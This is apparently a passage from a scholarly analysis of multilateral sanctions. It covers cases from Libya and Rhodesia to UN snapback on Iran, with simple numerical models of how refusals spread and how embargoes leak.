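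Even with French support, the threat could have failed for either of two reasons. Saddam Hussein already distrusted American promises, and the ultimatum proved him right. Iraq also had no stockpiles of banned weapons left to surrender, so it could comply only by proving that it had none.

Washington carried out its threat because it could, as Voeten's argument would suggest. Its troops were already in the Gulf, and bringing them home would have been humiliating. But the refusals left it with less support. Turkish leaders lacked the political cover that a UN resolution had given them in 1990, and on 1 March Turkey's parliament voted against letting American troops cross into northern Iraq. In January, two-thirds of Canadians told pollsters that they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Thompson notes that the United States later had considerable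 difficulty finding help with peacekeeping and reconstruction.

On Thompson's theory, it is hard to see the episode as a failure of the Council, because the Council's decisions would convey no information if it approved every request. Many commentators did call it a failure, as Thompson (2009) recalls in *Screening power*.

The comparison also suggests that a power loses influence by refusing. In 1990 France and the Soviet Union could shape the deadline and the wording because Washington wanted their votes. Bush later gave the limits of the UN mandate as one reason for not marching on Baghdad. By refusing in 2003, France and Russia avoided endorsing the war but lost most of their say over its aims. A refusing power may therefore be unable to restrain the sender, even if the target hopes it will.

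### Libya and the trial in the Netherlands

In Libya's case, a group of smaller states jointly refused to enforce the sanctions after they had been in place for six years. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over for trial in an American or British court. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it, and in 1993 it froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of some oil equipment to the country. Libya could still sell its oil. Muammar Qaddafi's government offered a trial in a neutral country, but Washington and London rejected the offer for years.

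At a June 1998 meeting in Burkina Faso, leaders of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), to which nearly every African state belonged, declared that their countries would stop applying the sanctions from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The declaration was itself a compellent threat, aimed at the two senders. The leaders also stopped applying the ban immediately for flights with a religious or humanitarian purpose or on OAU business, and several heads of state flew to Tripoli.

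On 24 August, the United States and Britain offered a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges under Scottish law. The Council endorsed the offer three days later and promised to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived. Libya handed them over in April 1999.

The timing strongly suggests that the refusal caused the concession. The flight ban worked only as long as other countries blocked flights to and from Libya, and fifty governments were about to stop doing so. Ian Hurd argues in a 2005 *International Organization* article that Libya had worn down the sanctions' legitimacy until the two senders had to compromise.

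But the two governments also faced other pressures to make the concession. Britain had elected a new government in 1997 that was more open to the idea. In February 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Libya's complaint against the two governments. Some of the victims' relatives wanted a trial anywhere possible. A neutral trial also had some appeal as a test of whether Qaddafi had meant his offer. Since all this was under way before June, the African decision more likely determined when the two governments made the concession than whether they would ever consider one.

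The threat still had some use after the refusal. Washington and London dropped their demand to hold the trial in one of their own countries but kept Scottish law and Scottish judges. Libya accepted this smaller demand and handed over the suspects, which six years of sanctions had not achieved. Crystal follows Jentleson and Whytock in describing elites inside the target as either circuit breakers, who block outside pressure, or transmission belts, who pass it on to the ruler. Libyan elites could probably defend a trial outside the accusers' countries more easily, so fewer of them had a reason to block it.

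### How one refusal leads to another

The African leaders declared their refusal together, so none of them had to defy the Council alone. Refusals can also spread without a meeting, because when one state stops enforcing an embargo, the states still enforcing it lose more business to that state and expect the embargo to achieve less.

Suppose five states enforce an embargo. Each participant gains 12 for every state taking part, including itself, so each gains 60 when all five do. Taking part costs the sender (A) 10, B 25, C 35 and D 46, and these costs each rise by 3 whenever a state leaves. Then E, a major power, refuses to enforce the embargo for reasons of its own.

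| States left | Worth of taking part | Highest cost among them | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48 | 49 (D) | D leaves |
| 3 | 36 | 41 (C) | C leaves |
| 2 | 24 | 34 (B) | B leaves |
| 1 | 12 | 22 (A) | the sender gives up |

All four were willing to enforce the embargo before E refused. If D's initial cost had been 40 instead of 46, D would have kept enforcing it, and so would the other three. Whether a refusal spreads therefore depends largely on how close the next most reluctant enforcer is to its limit, and outsiders often can't see that.

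The example omits another reason real enforcers have to leave. If the embargo works, a state that kept trading benefits too. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma in later work on how states enforce international law. This incentive also explains why states that signed up willingly may start to cheat, a problem Drezner (2000) emphasises.

The sender can stop the spread by offering concessions or payments. Baker spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side-payments for votes, and Burgess says a leading state helps hold a coalition together by taking on burdens. In the example, the sender can keep D by paying it just over 1. If the sender waits until D has left, it must pay just over 5 to keep C, and if C leaves too, just over 10 to keep B.

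## Trade with the target by states that do not enforce

The target can also pay other states to keep trading with it. In January 1980 Jimmy Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit the embargo. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, describes how the promise failed. Within days the Soviet government offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina announced that it would not take part. Australia and then Canada began to sell more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after he took office.

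The Soviet Union got its grain despite the embargo, but it paid extra for some of it. Trade that gets around an embargo usually costs the target more, and the amount of leakage depends on how large that extra cost is.

### How an embargo leaks

Suppose the target exports 100 tonnes of a metal each year. Each tonne costs 4 to produce and sells for 10, so the trade earns a profit of 600, which a perfect embargo would eliminate. Some buyers decline to join the embargo. They know the target has few other customers, so they buy only 90 tonnes and pay only 8 per tonne. The target's profit falls to 360. It still sells 90% of the original tonnage but escapes only 60% of the loss the sender intended, so leakage (L) is 0.6.

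The remaining buyers save 2 on every tonne, which gives them a reason to stay out of the embargo. Chinese refiners, for example, have bought Iranian oil at a discount. But the discount also attracts other buyers. If they bid the price up to 9.50 and the target sells all 100 tonnes again, its profit recovers to 550 and leakage rises to 92%. Most of that recovery comes from the higher price rather than the extra 10 tonnes. Trade figures can therefore overstate how much an embargo leaks, and a new buyer can help the target more than the size of its purchases suggests.

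Imports work the same way in reverse, with the target paying a premium. Drezner cites a result from trade theory that if many countries make the same good, a sender acting alone can change the prices the target pays only if it has more than half of the capacity to produce that good. Few countries hold that large a share of capacity for long, so senders look for partners.

Goods also reach the target through countries that neither make nor use them. In 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, the introduction to Bryan Early's book *Busted Sanctions*, describes one way around this. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in its own currency, and Iranians used the money to buy Turkish gold. When the direct shipments drew attention, traders sent the gold through Dubai, in the United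 Arab Emirates. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Each traveller could legally bring in 50 kilograms, so August's 36 tonnes would have needed at least 720 trips. Most couriers carried the gold in their hand luggage.

Some governments cannot stop trade with the target even if they want to. After the Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1992, more than a thousand lorries a week crossed between Macedonia and Serbia. Albania could not close its border either, despite its poor relations with Serbia. Some trade would therefore get through an embargo even if every government supported it, and a major power that refuses to enforce the embargo adds to that trade.

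### Traders and patrons

Sanctions-busting is trade or aid from a third state that replaces what sanctions cut off. Early divides it into two kinds. In commercial sanctions-busting, private firms trade with the target for profit. Their government may protect them from the state that imposed the sanctions, but it doesn't pay for the trade. In political sanctions-busting, a government gives the target aid because it wants the sanctions to fail. This is expensive, so Early expects it only from a government with a strong political motive, money to spare, and no profitable trade that would achieve the same result.

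China supports North Korea for political reasons. It gave the country an average of 195,000 tonnes of food a year between 1996 and 2005. By 2012 it accounted for 84% of North Korea's foreign trade, some of which it probably subsidised. Few governments could afford this for long, though the Soviet Union and later Venezuela gave similar support to Cuba.

Trade with the target for commercial reasons is much more common, and the sender's allies do a lot of it. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009) examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that the sender's close allies were more likely than other states to trade with the target in this way. Early argues that an alliance gives a government political cover, because the sender does not want to fall out with it. After the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa over apartheid in the 1980s, South African trade with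 Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan grew, although all four had limited sanctions of their own. Whether a state publicly refuses to enforce sanctions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will trade with the target.

Early used 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 to estimate how much trade with the target weakens sanctions. He counted a state as a commercial sanctions-buster if it was a major trading partner of the target and sharply increased that trade after the sanctions began. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), he reports that a single such state made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year and made the United States 7% more likely to give up.

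The 30% reduction applies to the chance that sanctions succeed in a given year, which is small. If that chance is 5%, one sanctions-buster would lower it to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of success would fall from about 40% to about 30%, provided that the sender keeps the sanctions in place. This loss is substantial, but it would not make most sanctions hopeless.

When a target's foreign aid rose by about $230 million in a year, sanctions were 9% less likely to succeed and 41% more likely to end in failure. When its aid fell by a similar amount, they were 9% more likely to succeed and 30% less likely to end in failure. A target that relies on a patron can therefore hold out longer, but the patron can end its resistance by withdrawing aid.

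These estimates could be too high. A government that has already decided to hold out has more reason to look for new suppliers, so some of the failures that Early links to sanctions-busting might have happened anyway. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the most widely used collection of sanctions cases and recorded whether a "black knight" had helped the target at any time during each case. Most earlier studies that used this record found no effect from such help. Early replies that a single yes or no does not show how much help came or when, which seems a fair objection.

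### Whether more participants help

If leakage weakens sanctions, a larger coalition should do better than a sender acting alone. Researchers expected to find this, but for a long time they did not.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) covered 99 cases since the Second World War, mostly to explain why states join sanctions. She found more cooperation when an international organisation had called for it and when the main sender accepted visible costs of its own. She assumed that sanctions without partners would probably be futile.

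Drezner questioned that assumption using the Hufbauer collection for 1914 to 1990, leaving out cases ended by regular military force. The collection includes ratings of how much help the main sender got from other states, and Drezner first checked that these ratings correspond to real economic pressure.

| Cooperation with the main sender | Cases | Share of the target's trade that was with the senders | Cost to the target as a share of national product |
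| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 1.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Modest | 15 | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Significant | 10 | 56.2% | 3.6% |

More cooperation among the sanctioning states clearly hurt the target more. It was associated with larger concessions when an international organisation backed the sanctions, but without that backing it was associated with smaller concessions than the main sender got by acting alone.

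Drezner then tested three possible reasons. The first was that senders look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where sanctions would fail anyway, but cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states. The second was that a coalition has to unite around a principle, such as sovereignty, and then cannot compromise, but disputes over sovereignty did not last longer than others. The third was that enforcement can fail, either because smugglers get round the sanctions or because governments change their minds. The costs in the table count against smuggling as the main explanation, since they rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved. He concludes that the main problem is governments that join and later leave, as in the grain embargo, because the target expects them to leave and waits.

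But his estimates also suggest, though he does not dwell on it, that an organisation's approval may help little if few states act on it. In his model of how much the target conceded, where a higher score means larger concessions, a lone sender scores −0.59, other things being equal. Significant cooperation scores −2.38 without an organisation and −0.11 with one, but minor cooperation with an organisation scores −0.75, slightly worse than acting alone. The estimate for minor cooperation is imprecise, however, and only 24 of his cases had an organisation's approval.

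The model also holds the economic damage to the target constant, so these scores omit the main benefit of having partners, which is that they increase the damage. By a rough combination of his figures, each step up in cooperation costs the target another 0.7% of its national product. That raises the score by about 0.15, which offsets only about a quarter of the 0.59 by which the step itself lowers the score if no organisation is involved.

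If Drezner is right, a power that refuses at the outset may do less harm than one that joins and then leaves. When a power leaves later, the target learns that waiting works. The sender can plan around an early refusal, and the target learns nothing from it about how firmly the remaining enforcers are committed.

Other researchers looked for the explanation in bargaining. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan 2002) uses a spatial model, which treats each possible settlement as a point on a map and assumes that every government prefers points closer to its own ideal. Suppose one sender cares mostly about a target's weapons and another about its political prisoners. The target can release the prisoners and keep the weapons, which may satisfy the second sender and split the coalition. It has no such option against a single sender. In a simple test, the model was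 consistent with the record. *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg 1999) also tries to explain why sanctions by many states often do more economic damage but get weaker political results.

Bapat and Morgan (2009) reached a different conclusion in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*. They used a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found that sanctions by several states worked more often than sanctions by one.

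### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

TIES includes threats that never led to sanctions, which the older collection mostly missed. The omission could matter a great deal, because a target that expects severe sanctions may give in before they begin.

In a hypothetical set of 100 threats, broad coalitions make 50 and lone senders make 50. Of the coalitions' targets, 30 comply at once. The other 20 are stubborn, and only 4 of them give way after sanctions start. Of the lone senders' targets, 10 comply at once, and 12 of the other 40 give way after sanctions start.

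| | Success among sanctions imposed | Success among all threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad coalition | 4 of 20 (20%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Lone sender | 12 of 40 (30%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

A researcher who counts only the sanctions that senders imposed would conclude that coalitions do worse, although in this example they do much better.

In the real data, such an effect could be large. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) analysed 842 TIES cases from 1971 to 2000, of which 664 began with a threat. In exactly half of those 664, the sender never imposed sanctions, either because the target gave way or because the sender dropped the matter. The New York Times (2022) reports that, in another data set, imposed sanctions achieved about half of their goals at least in part and about 35% completely. It adds that success rates are higher in a data set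 that also counts threats.

Results in this field often depend on which other factors a researcher includes, so Bapat and colleagues also ran a regression with every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier studies had proposed, 262,143 in all. Two factors, the involvement of an international institution and severe cost to the target, raised the chance of success in almost any combination, both for threats and for sanctions already imposed. Having more than one sender had no consistent effect.

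This partly supports Drezner's view of the value of institutions, which he based on different data and a different method. It also suggests why the number of participants is such a poor guide. A participant that barely trades with the target adds hardly any cost. A major power that trades little with the target could still do harm by blocking an institution's support. But TIES counts negotiated settlements as successes and relies on rough judgements of how severe a cost was. The study also reports correlations, which may arise because institutions choose to support the threats most likely to work.

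Selection can also hide the harm from a state's refusal to enforce sanctions. A sender may never threaten sanctions if it expects a great power to replace all the trade it cuts off, so the cases with the most leakage would be missing from both collections.

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that writers on sanctions concentrate on famous disputes between enemies, in which targets concede least because they fear that giving way will invite more demands. He contrasts Iraq after 1990 with Israel in 1991–92. Iraq lost about half its national product to the most widely supported sanctions in modern history, but the sanctions did not get it to leave Kuwait. In Israel's case, George H. W. Bush withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to secure a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories, and a new Israeli government agreed to the freeze in August 1992. The United States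 acted alone, but it didn't need partners because no other government was likely to offer Israel the same guarantees.

### Rhodesia and its neighbours

Leakage was heavy from the start in Rhodesia, a British colony where about 220,000 white people governed some four million Africans. Ian Smith's government declared independence on 11 November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain ruled out an invasion and turned to sanctions. In January 1966 Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, said that they might end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months". But Hufbauer, in an essay for Cato Unbound, lists Rhodesia among the cases in which informed officials expected sanctions to do little beyond satisfying public outrage.

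In December 1966 the Security Council imposed the UN's first mandatory sanctions, banning trade with Rhodesia in oil, arms, chrome, tobacco and several other goods. In May 1968 it extended the ban to nearly all trade. The United States voted for both resolutions.

South Africa and Portugal refused to apply the sanctions against Rhodesia. Rhodesia had no coast, and its railways ran to South Africa and to the ports of Mozambique, which Portugal ruled. The embargo therefore depended most on the two governments that refused to enforce it. In Early's terms, their help to Rhodesia was partly commercial and partly political. Both profited from the trade, but South Africa's leaders also feared that if sanctions brought down one white government, theirs would be next, and Portugal was fighting independence movements in its own African colonies.

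Oil seemed to be Rhodesia's weak point. A pipeline carried it from the Mozambican port of Beira to the country's only refinery, and in April 1966 the Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bringing oil to Beira for Rhodesia. The Royal Navy patrolled off the port from March 1966 until Mozambique became independent in June 1975, using some 76 warships in turn, and the pipeline stayed shut.

But the Council's mandate covered only Beira. For nearly a decade, Britain used its navy to block oil shipments through that port but tolerated deliveries by other routes. Refined oil reached Rhodesia by rail from Lourenço Marques, Mozambique's other main port, and overland from South Africa. Britain traded heavily with South Africa and did not want to confront it. Thomas Bingham's official inquiry reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had supplied much of this oil, although the British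 government was a major shareholder in BP. In 1968 the companies arranged for the French firm Total to make the deliveries and supplied it with the same amount of oil in South Africa. British ministers learned of the arrangement that year and let it continue.

Traders also got Rhodesian exports past the sanctions. They sold minerals and tobacco to firms in Western Europe and Japan with papers that gave South Africa or Mozambique as the country of origin. Rhodesia's exports fell by more than a third in 1966, but by 1971 they had nearly returned to their 1965 value. The economy grew quickly from 1968 to 1974.

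In the earlier numerical example, the target stopped complying once leakage passed 56%, however sure it was of punishment. Rhodesia kept roughly three-fifths of its exports even in the worst year, but leakage was lower than that because its exporters accepted discounts and its importers paid premiums. Tobacco farmers suffered badly, and the government had to buy crops it could not sell. By 1971, however, leakage had probably passed 56%. The demand was also enormous, since it required Smith's supporters to give up control of the state. Drezner cites the sociologist Johan Galtung's observation that defying the sanctions became part of how Rhodesia's leaders saw themselves, which would have made the demand even harder to accept.

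### The American exception for chrome

All this came before the United States openly broke the embargo. Steelmakers use chrome to make stainless steel, and Rhodesia had some of the world's best ore. After the UN ban, American companies bought more from the Soviet Union, at rising prices. Senator Harry F. Byrd Jr. of Virginia objected that the United States was making itself dependent on its main enemy for a strategic material. Union Carbide and Foote Mineral, which owned mines in Rhodesia, lobbied for a change.

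The Byrd Amendment stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from any non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. It did not mention Rhodesia. Richard Nixon signed it in November 1971 as part of a military procurement law, and it took effect in January 1972. The security case for it was weak, since the government's stockpile held more chrome than officials thought it needed.

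Other governments objected at once. In February 1972 the Security Council declared that any law allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome would breach a member's obligations, and the United States abstained. Charles Diggs, a congressman from Michigan, and others sued to stop the imports. A federal appeals court agreed that Congress had disregarded a treaty commitment, but held that it had the power to do so. The American government then reported the shipments to the UN's sanctions committee, so this breach was open, unlike the trade in relabelled cargoes that other countries were buying.

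American imports from Rhodesia were worth about $14 million in 1965. By 1969 they had fallen to almost nothing, apart from some ore that Union Carbide had paid for before the ban and was later allowed to import. Imports rose to roughly $13 million in 1972 and several tens of millions a year by the mid-1970s, and a growing share was ferrochrome, a processed alloy. The trade ended after Jimmy Carter signed the repeal of the Byrd Amendment in March 1977. Rhodesia's total exports were worth several hundred million dollars a year while the amendment was in force, so American purchases probably never exceeded a few per cent of them.

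### What moved Salisbury

Rhodesia's government made its first big concession in September 1976, when Prime Minister Ian Smith accepted majority rule within two years. By then the UN sanctions were almost ten years old and the United States was still buying Rhodesian chrome, but two other things had changed.

The first was the war against African guerrillas, who attacked from bases in Zambia and Mozambique from late 1972. After Mozambique became independent in 1975, they could attack across most of Rhodesia's long eastern border. Fighting them took a growing share of the budget and kept white men away from their jobs for months at a time.

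The second was the neighbours' position. In March 1976 Mozambique's new government closed the border and applied the sanctions, which cut Rhodesia off from both Beira and Lourenço Marques. After that, nearly all its trade had to pass through South Africa. John Vorster, the South African prime minister, had decided that a moderate black government next door would be safer than an endless war. South Africa withdrew helicopter crews that had been helping the Rhodesians, and shipments of fuel and arms slowed. In September Vorster and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, met Smith in Pretoria, and five days later Smith announced his concession on the radio.

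This fits Early's finding on aid that a target dependent on one patron is vulnerable if that patron withdraws support. The sanctions had helped make Rhodesia dependent on South Africa by closing its other routes, so they probably contributed more than one would infer from the trade figures up to 1974. But they contributed by giving South Africa leverage, and they could not make South Africa use it.

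After the concession, Smith reached an agreement in 1978 with African leaders inside the country, and in 1979 Bishop Abel Muzorewa became prime minister of a government in which white officials kept much of their power. No major government recognised it, and the war went on. Sanctions had more effect at this stage, because Muzorewa and the white politicians wanted recognition and normal trade, and Britain could offer both. The talks at Lancaster House in London ended in December 1979 with a ceasefire and a plan for new elections. Zambia and Mozambique, worn down by Rhodesian raids, had pressed the guerrilla leaders to accept.

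The American breach therefore seems to have been a minor cause of the sanctions' failure. Rhodesia's exports had nearly recovered before it began, and Smith conceded while it was still going on. An outright American refusal to enforce the sanctions in 1966 might have weakened them more, but Rhodesia would still have needed South African and Portuguese railways to sell anything to the United States.

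The breach may still have helped Smith in ways that the export share does not measure. The American purchases brought in dollars, which Rhodesia needed for imports. They probably also raised the price of its chrome, because a buyer that does not have to hide can pay closer to the market rate, as the new buyers did in the metal example. The purchases gave other governments an easy reply to complaints about their own traders, but many of those traders had been buying for years, so it is hard to say how much new business followed.

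The American law may have had its largest effect on expectations. A government waiting for an embargo to collapse would naturally be encouraged when the most powerful state that voted for it passes a law against it. But this effect is difficult to separate from the effects of other events. A week after Nixon signed the amendment, Britain agreed terms with Smith that would have postponed majority rule for decades. The plan failed only because a British commission found that most Africans rejected it. The Rhodesian government had good reason in late 1971 to think it could outlast the embargo, and the British offer was probably a stronger reason than the American law.

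## Security Council authority and the monitoring of sanctions

The Byrd Amendment violated the UN sanctions on Rhodesia but did not end them. Other UN members still had a legal duty to apply them, and the UN's sanctions committee kept collecting reports of violations. An existing Council measure remains legally binding when a major power ignores it, but its effect depends on what else that power can stop.

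### What the Council supplies

Sanctions that the Security Council imposes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind all 193 members, because Article 25 commits them to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, this duty overrides their obligations under other treaties. Banks then have to freeze the target's assets even in countries that have no quarrel with it, and a government that would rather not offend the target can say it has no choice.

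The Council usually also sets up a committee of its fifteen members to run the sanctions. The one for Iran is the 1737 Committee, named after a resolution of December 2006. It keeps the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze, rules on exemptions, and reviews states' reports. According to Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran*, the chair circulates a proposal, and the committee adopts it unless at least one member objects within ten days.

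Many committees have a panel of experts, a small group of specialists who investigate violations and suggest how to enforce the sanctions better. The Council created the panel on Iran in 2010 with Resolution 1929. Experts cannot search a ship or force a bank to open its books, so they rely on what governments and companies will show them. But their findings don't come from any one government, which makes them harder to dismiss as propaganda.

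The Iran committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports, but the panel continues only if the Council renews its mandate.

### What a veto can stop

The veto favors the status quo. A permanent member can use it to block new sanctions or to stop the Council from lifting sanctions it imposed without an end date.

| Decision | What it takes | Can Russia or China stop it alone? |
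| --- | --- | --- |
| Impose new sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| Renew sanctions, or a panel, with an end date | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| Repeal sanctions that have no end date | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, but so can the United States, Britain or France |
| Add a name to a sanctions list | No objection in the committee | Yes |
| Put a subject on the Council's agenda | Nine votes | No |

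In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN sanctions on Mali. The sanctions had an end date, so the asset freezes and travel bans lapsed along with the panel that monitored them. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they remained in force when Russia ended their monitoring panel by vetoing its renewal in March 2024.

### How snapback reverses the veto

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and terminated its earlier sanctions. The Western governments then faced the risk that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

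Snapback solves this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The notification starts a period of thirty days.
3. Within that time, the Council is supposed to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions terminated. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
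4. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues. Otherwise the earlier resolutions apply again when the thirty days end.

The draft in the third step needs nine votes and no veto, like any other resolution. The United States, Britain or France can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, which Sedehi calls a reverse veto. Any one of them could both make the complaint and veto the draft, so it would not need an ally on the Council.

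Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the power to restore sanctions through snapback. The threat to use snapback probably became more believable as that date approached, because a government that waited past it would lose the option permanently. The deadline also gave Iran a reason to stall until then.

### The American attempt in 2020

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 with a memorandum headed "Ceasing U.S. Participation". In August 2020 his administration asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's non-performance and said the thirty-day period for restoring UN sanctions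 had begun.

The American case rested on the wording of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States by name among the participants. The Council had never changed that list. Britain, France and Germany replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had announced its departure. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the American move, and Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, declined to take it any further.

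In September the United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost no other government acted as if they were. Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not proceed while it was uncertain whether the process had started. The arms embargo expired in October as planned, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

### The European trigger in 2025

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany sent a notification of their own. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) summarises their evidence that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of this uranium, enriched to 60%, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. Iran was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges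 and had cut back inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons.

South Korea, as Council president, introduced the required draft on 8 September. In the vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing sanctions relief, nine members voted against, and South Korea and Guyana abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same margin. Neither draft came near the nine votes needed to pass, so the Western powers did not need to use their reverse veto.

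In the Western view, the sanctions returned during the night of 27–28 September. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no ..." (RFE/RL, 2025). But this time, according to Iran Watch (2025), a newsletter on Iran's weapons programmes, the UN reissued its list of sanctioned Iranians and companies on 28 September, and the European Union quickly passed the regulations its members needed.

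Snapback is automatic in that the Council doesn't have to adopt anything, but somebody still has to put the draft to a vote, republish the sanctions list and write the customs rules. In 2020 the people responsible for those tasks thought the United States had no right to invoke it, and the sanctions did not return in practice. Five years later the Council's presidency, the UN Secretariat and the European Union treated a snapback notification as valid. Russia and China rejected it, but none of these steps needed their consent.

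The difference was partly legal, because the three European states had never left the deal, and partly political. In 2020 they were trying to save it, but by 2025 they had given up on Iran's compliance.

### The two readings of Resolution 2231

In 2025, Britain's representative argued that a participant needs only to notify the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Britain was a participant and held that belief, with IAEA reports to support it.

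Russia, China and Iran made several arguments in reply, which Sedehi sets out.

The first argument concerns procedure. The deal, which the Council annexed to Resolution 2231, has its own system for settling disputes. A complaint goes to a joint commission of the participants for fifteen days, then to their foreign ministers for fifteen more. A participant that is still unsatisfied can ask an advisory board for a non-binding opinion, which the board has fifteen days to give, and the commission then has five days to consider it. The three governments said that no one could go to the Council before completing these steps. The Europeans had begun this procedure in 2020 but, by Sedehi's account, never took it through the later stages. They had also used the same argument against Iran, saying that it could not cut back its commitments before going through the dispute procedure.

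The stages take 50 days if they run one after another, and snapback takes 30 more, but the resolution had only 51 days left when the Europeans sent their letter. They could have started earlier, though, since Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years.

The second argument is that the Europeans did not act in good faith. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume, and the Europeans went ahead anyway. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also said that he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart and that American pressure had undone it.

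The third is that a state cannot claim rights under a bargain it has broken, which lawyers call the clean hands doctrine. After the American withdrawal, European governments failed to deliver much of the trade and banking that Iran had expected, and they kept some of their own sanctions. The International Court of Justice has treated the doctrine cautiously and has generally not accepted it, so Sedehi thinks the three governments would do better to rely on the wider principles of reciprocity and good faith.

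Russia and China also argue that all remaining restrictions ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. This argument depends on their others, because the resolution does not expire under its terms if the earlier sanctions have already returned. If the European notification was valid, those sanctions had returned three weeks before that date.

The European reading better fits the wording of the snapback clause, which mentions the advisory board only to say that the Council intends to consider "any opinion" from the board. This suggests that the board need not give one. The procedural objection still has some force, because the deal describes steps for taking a dispute to the Council and the Europeans did not complete them. In practice, each government has decided for itself which reading to follow.

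### Whether the threat moved Iran

The Europeans had offered to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 for a limited time if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear facilities, accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and resumed talks with the United States. Extending the resolution would have let them delay snapback without losing the power to trigger it.

Russia's first draft of the six-month extension appeared to preserve the Europeans' power to trigger snapback but would have removed it. According to Security Council Report, a clause in the draft would have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the deal during the extension. Russia and China later dropped the clause, but their draft still required nothing of Iran.

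In the Cairo agreement, Iran accepted procedures for inspections and apparently agreed to report on its enriched uranium, but it accepted no deadlines. The Europeans could not have checked its compliance before the thirty days ran out. Iran also refused to negotiate with Washington. In the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, Araghchi explains that the United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 and had attacked Iran during talks in June 2025, so Iranians had "no reason to trust Americans when it comes to negotiation".

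Iran therefore met one of the three conditions in part and rejected another. The threat probably led Iran to sign the Cairo agreement, or at least to sign it sooner, since Iran signed twelve days after the notification. But the threat did not secure what the Europeans had asked for.

The compliance formula suggests why even a nearly certain penalty might have failed. Snapback raised p by making the formal return of the sanctions almost inevitable, but the extra cost, K, was modest. The American representative called the UN measures "narrowly scoped" to nuclear, missile and conventional arms programmes, and American sanctions already caused most of the damage to Iran's wider economy. Russia and China had announced on 2 September that they considered the trigger void, so Iran could also expect leakage.

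The assurance was also weak. Britain, France and Germany could promise to delay the UN sanctions, but they could not promise that the United States would end its own sanctions or not bomb Iran again. That problem would have remained even if Russia and China had supported the Europeans.

The Cairo agreement did not last long. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) states that Iran never supplied the special report on the bombed facilities and the material in them. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded the information "without delay" and also asked the agency to report on Iran's compliance with the restored UN resolutions. Iran withdrew from the agreement the same day. The board's resolution was the immediate cause, but the return of the sanctions had already removed much of Iran's incentive to cooperate, because the Europeans had carried out their main threat.

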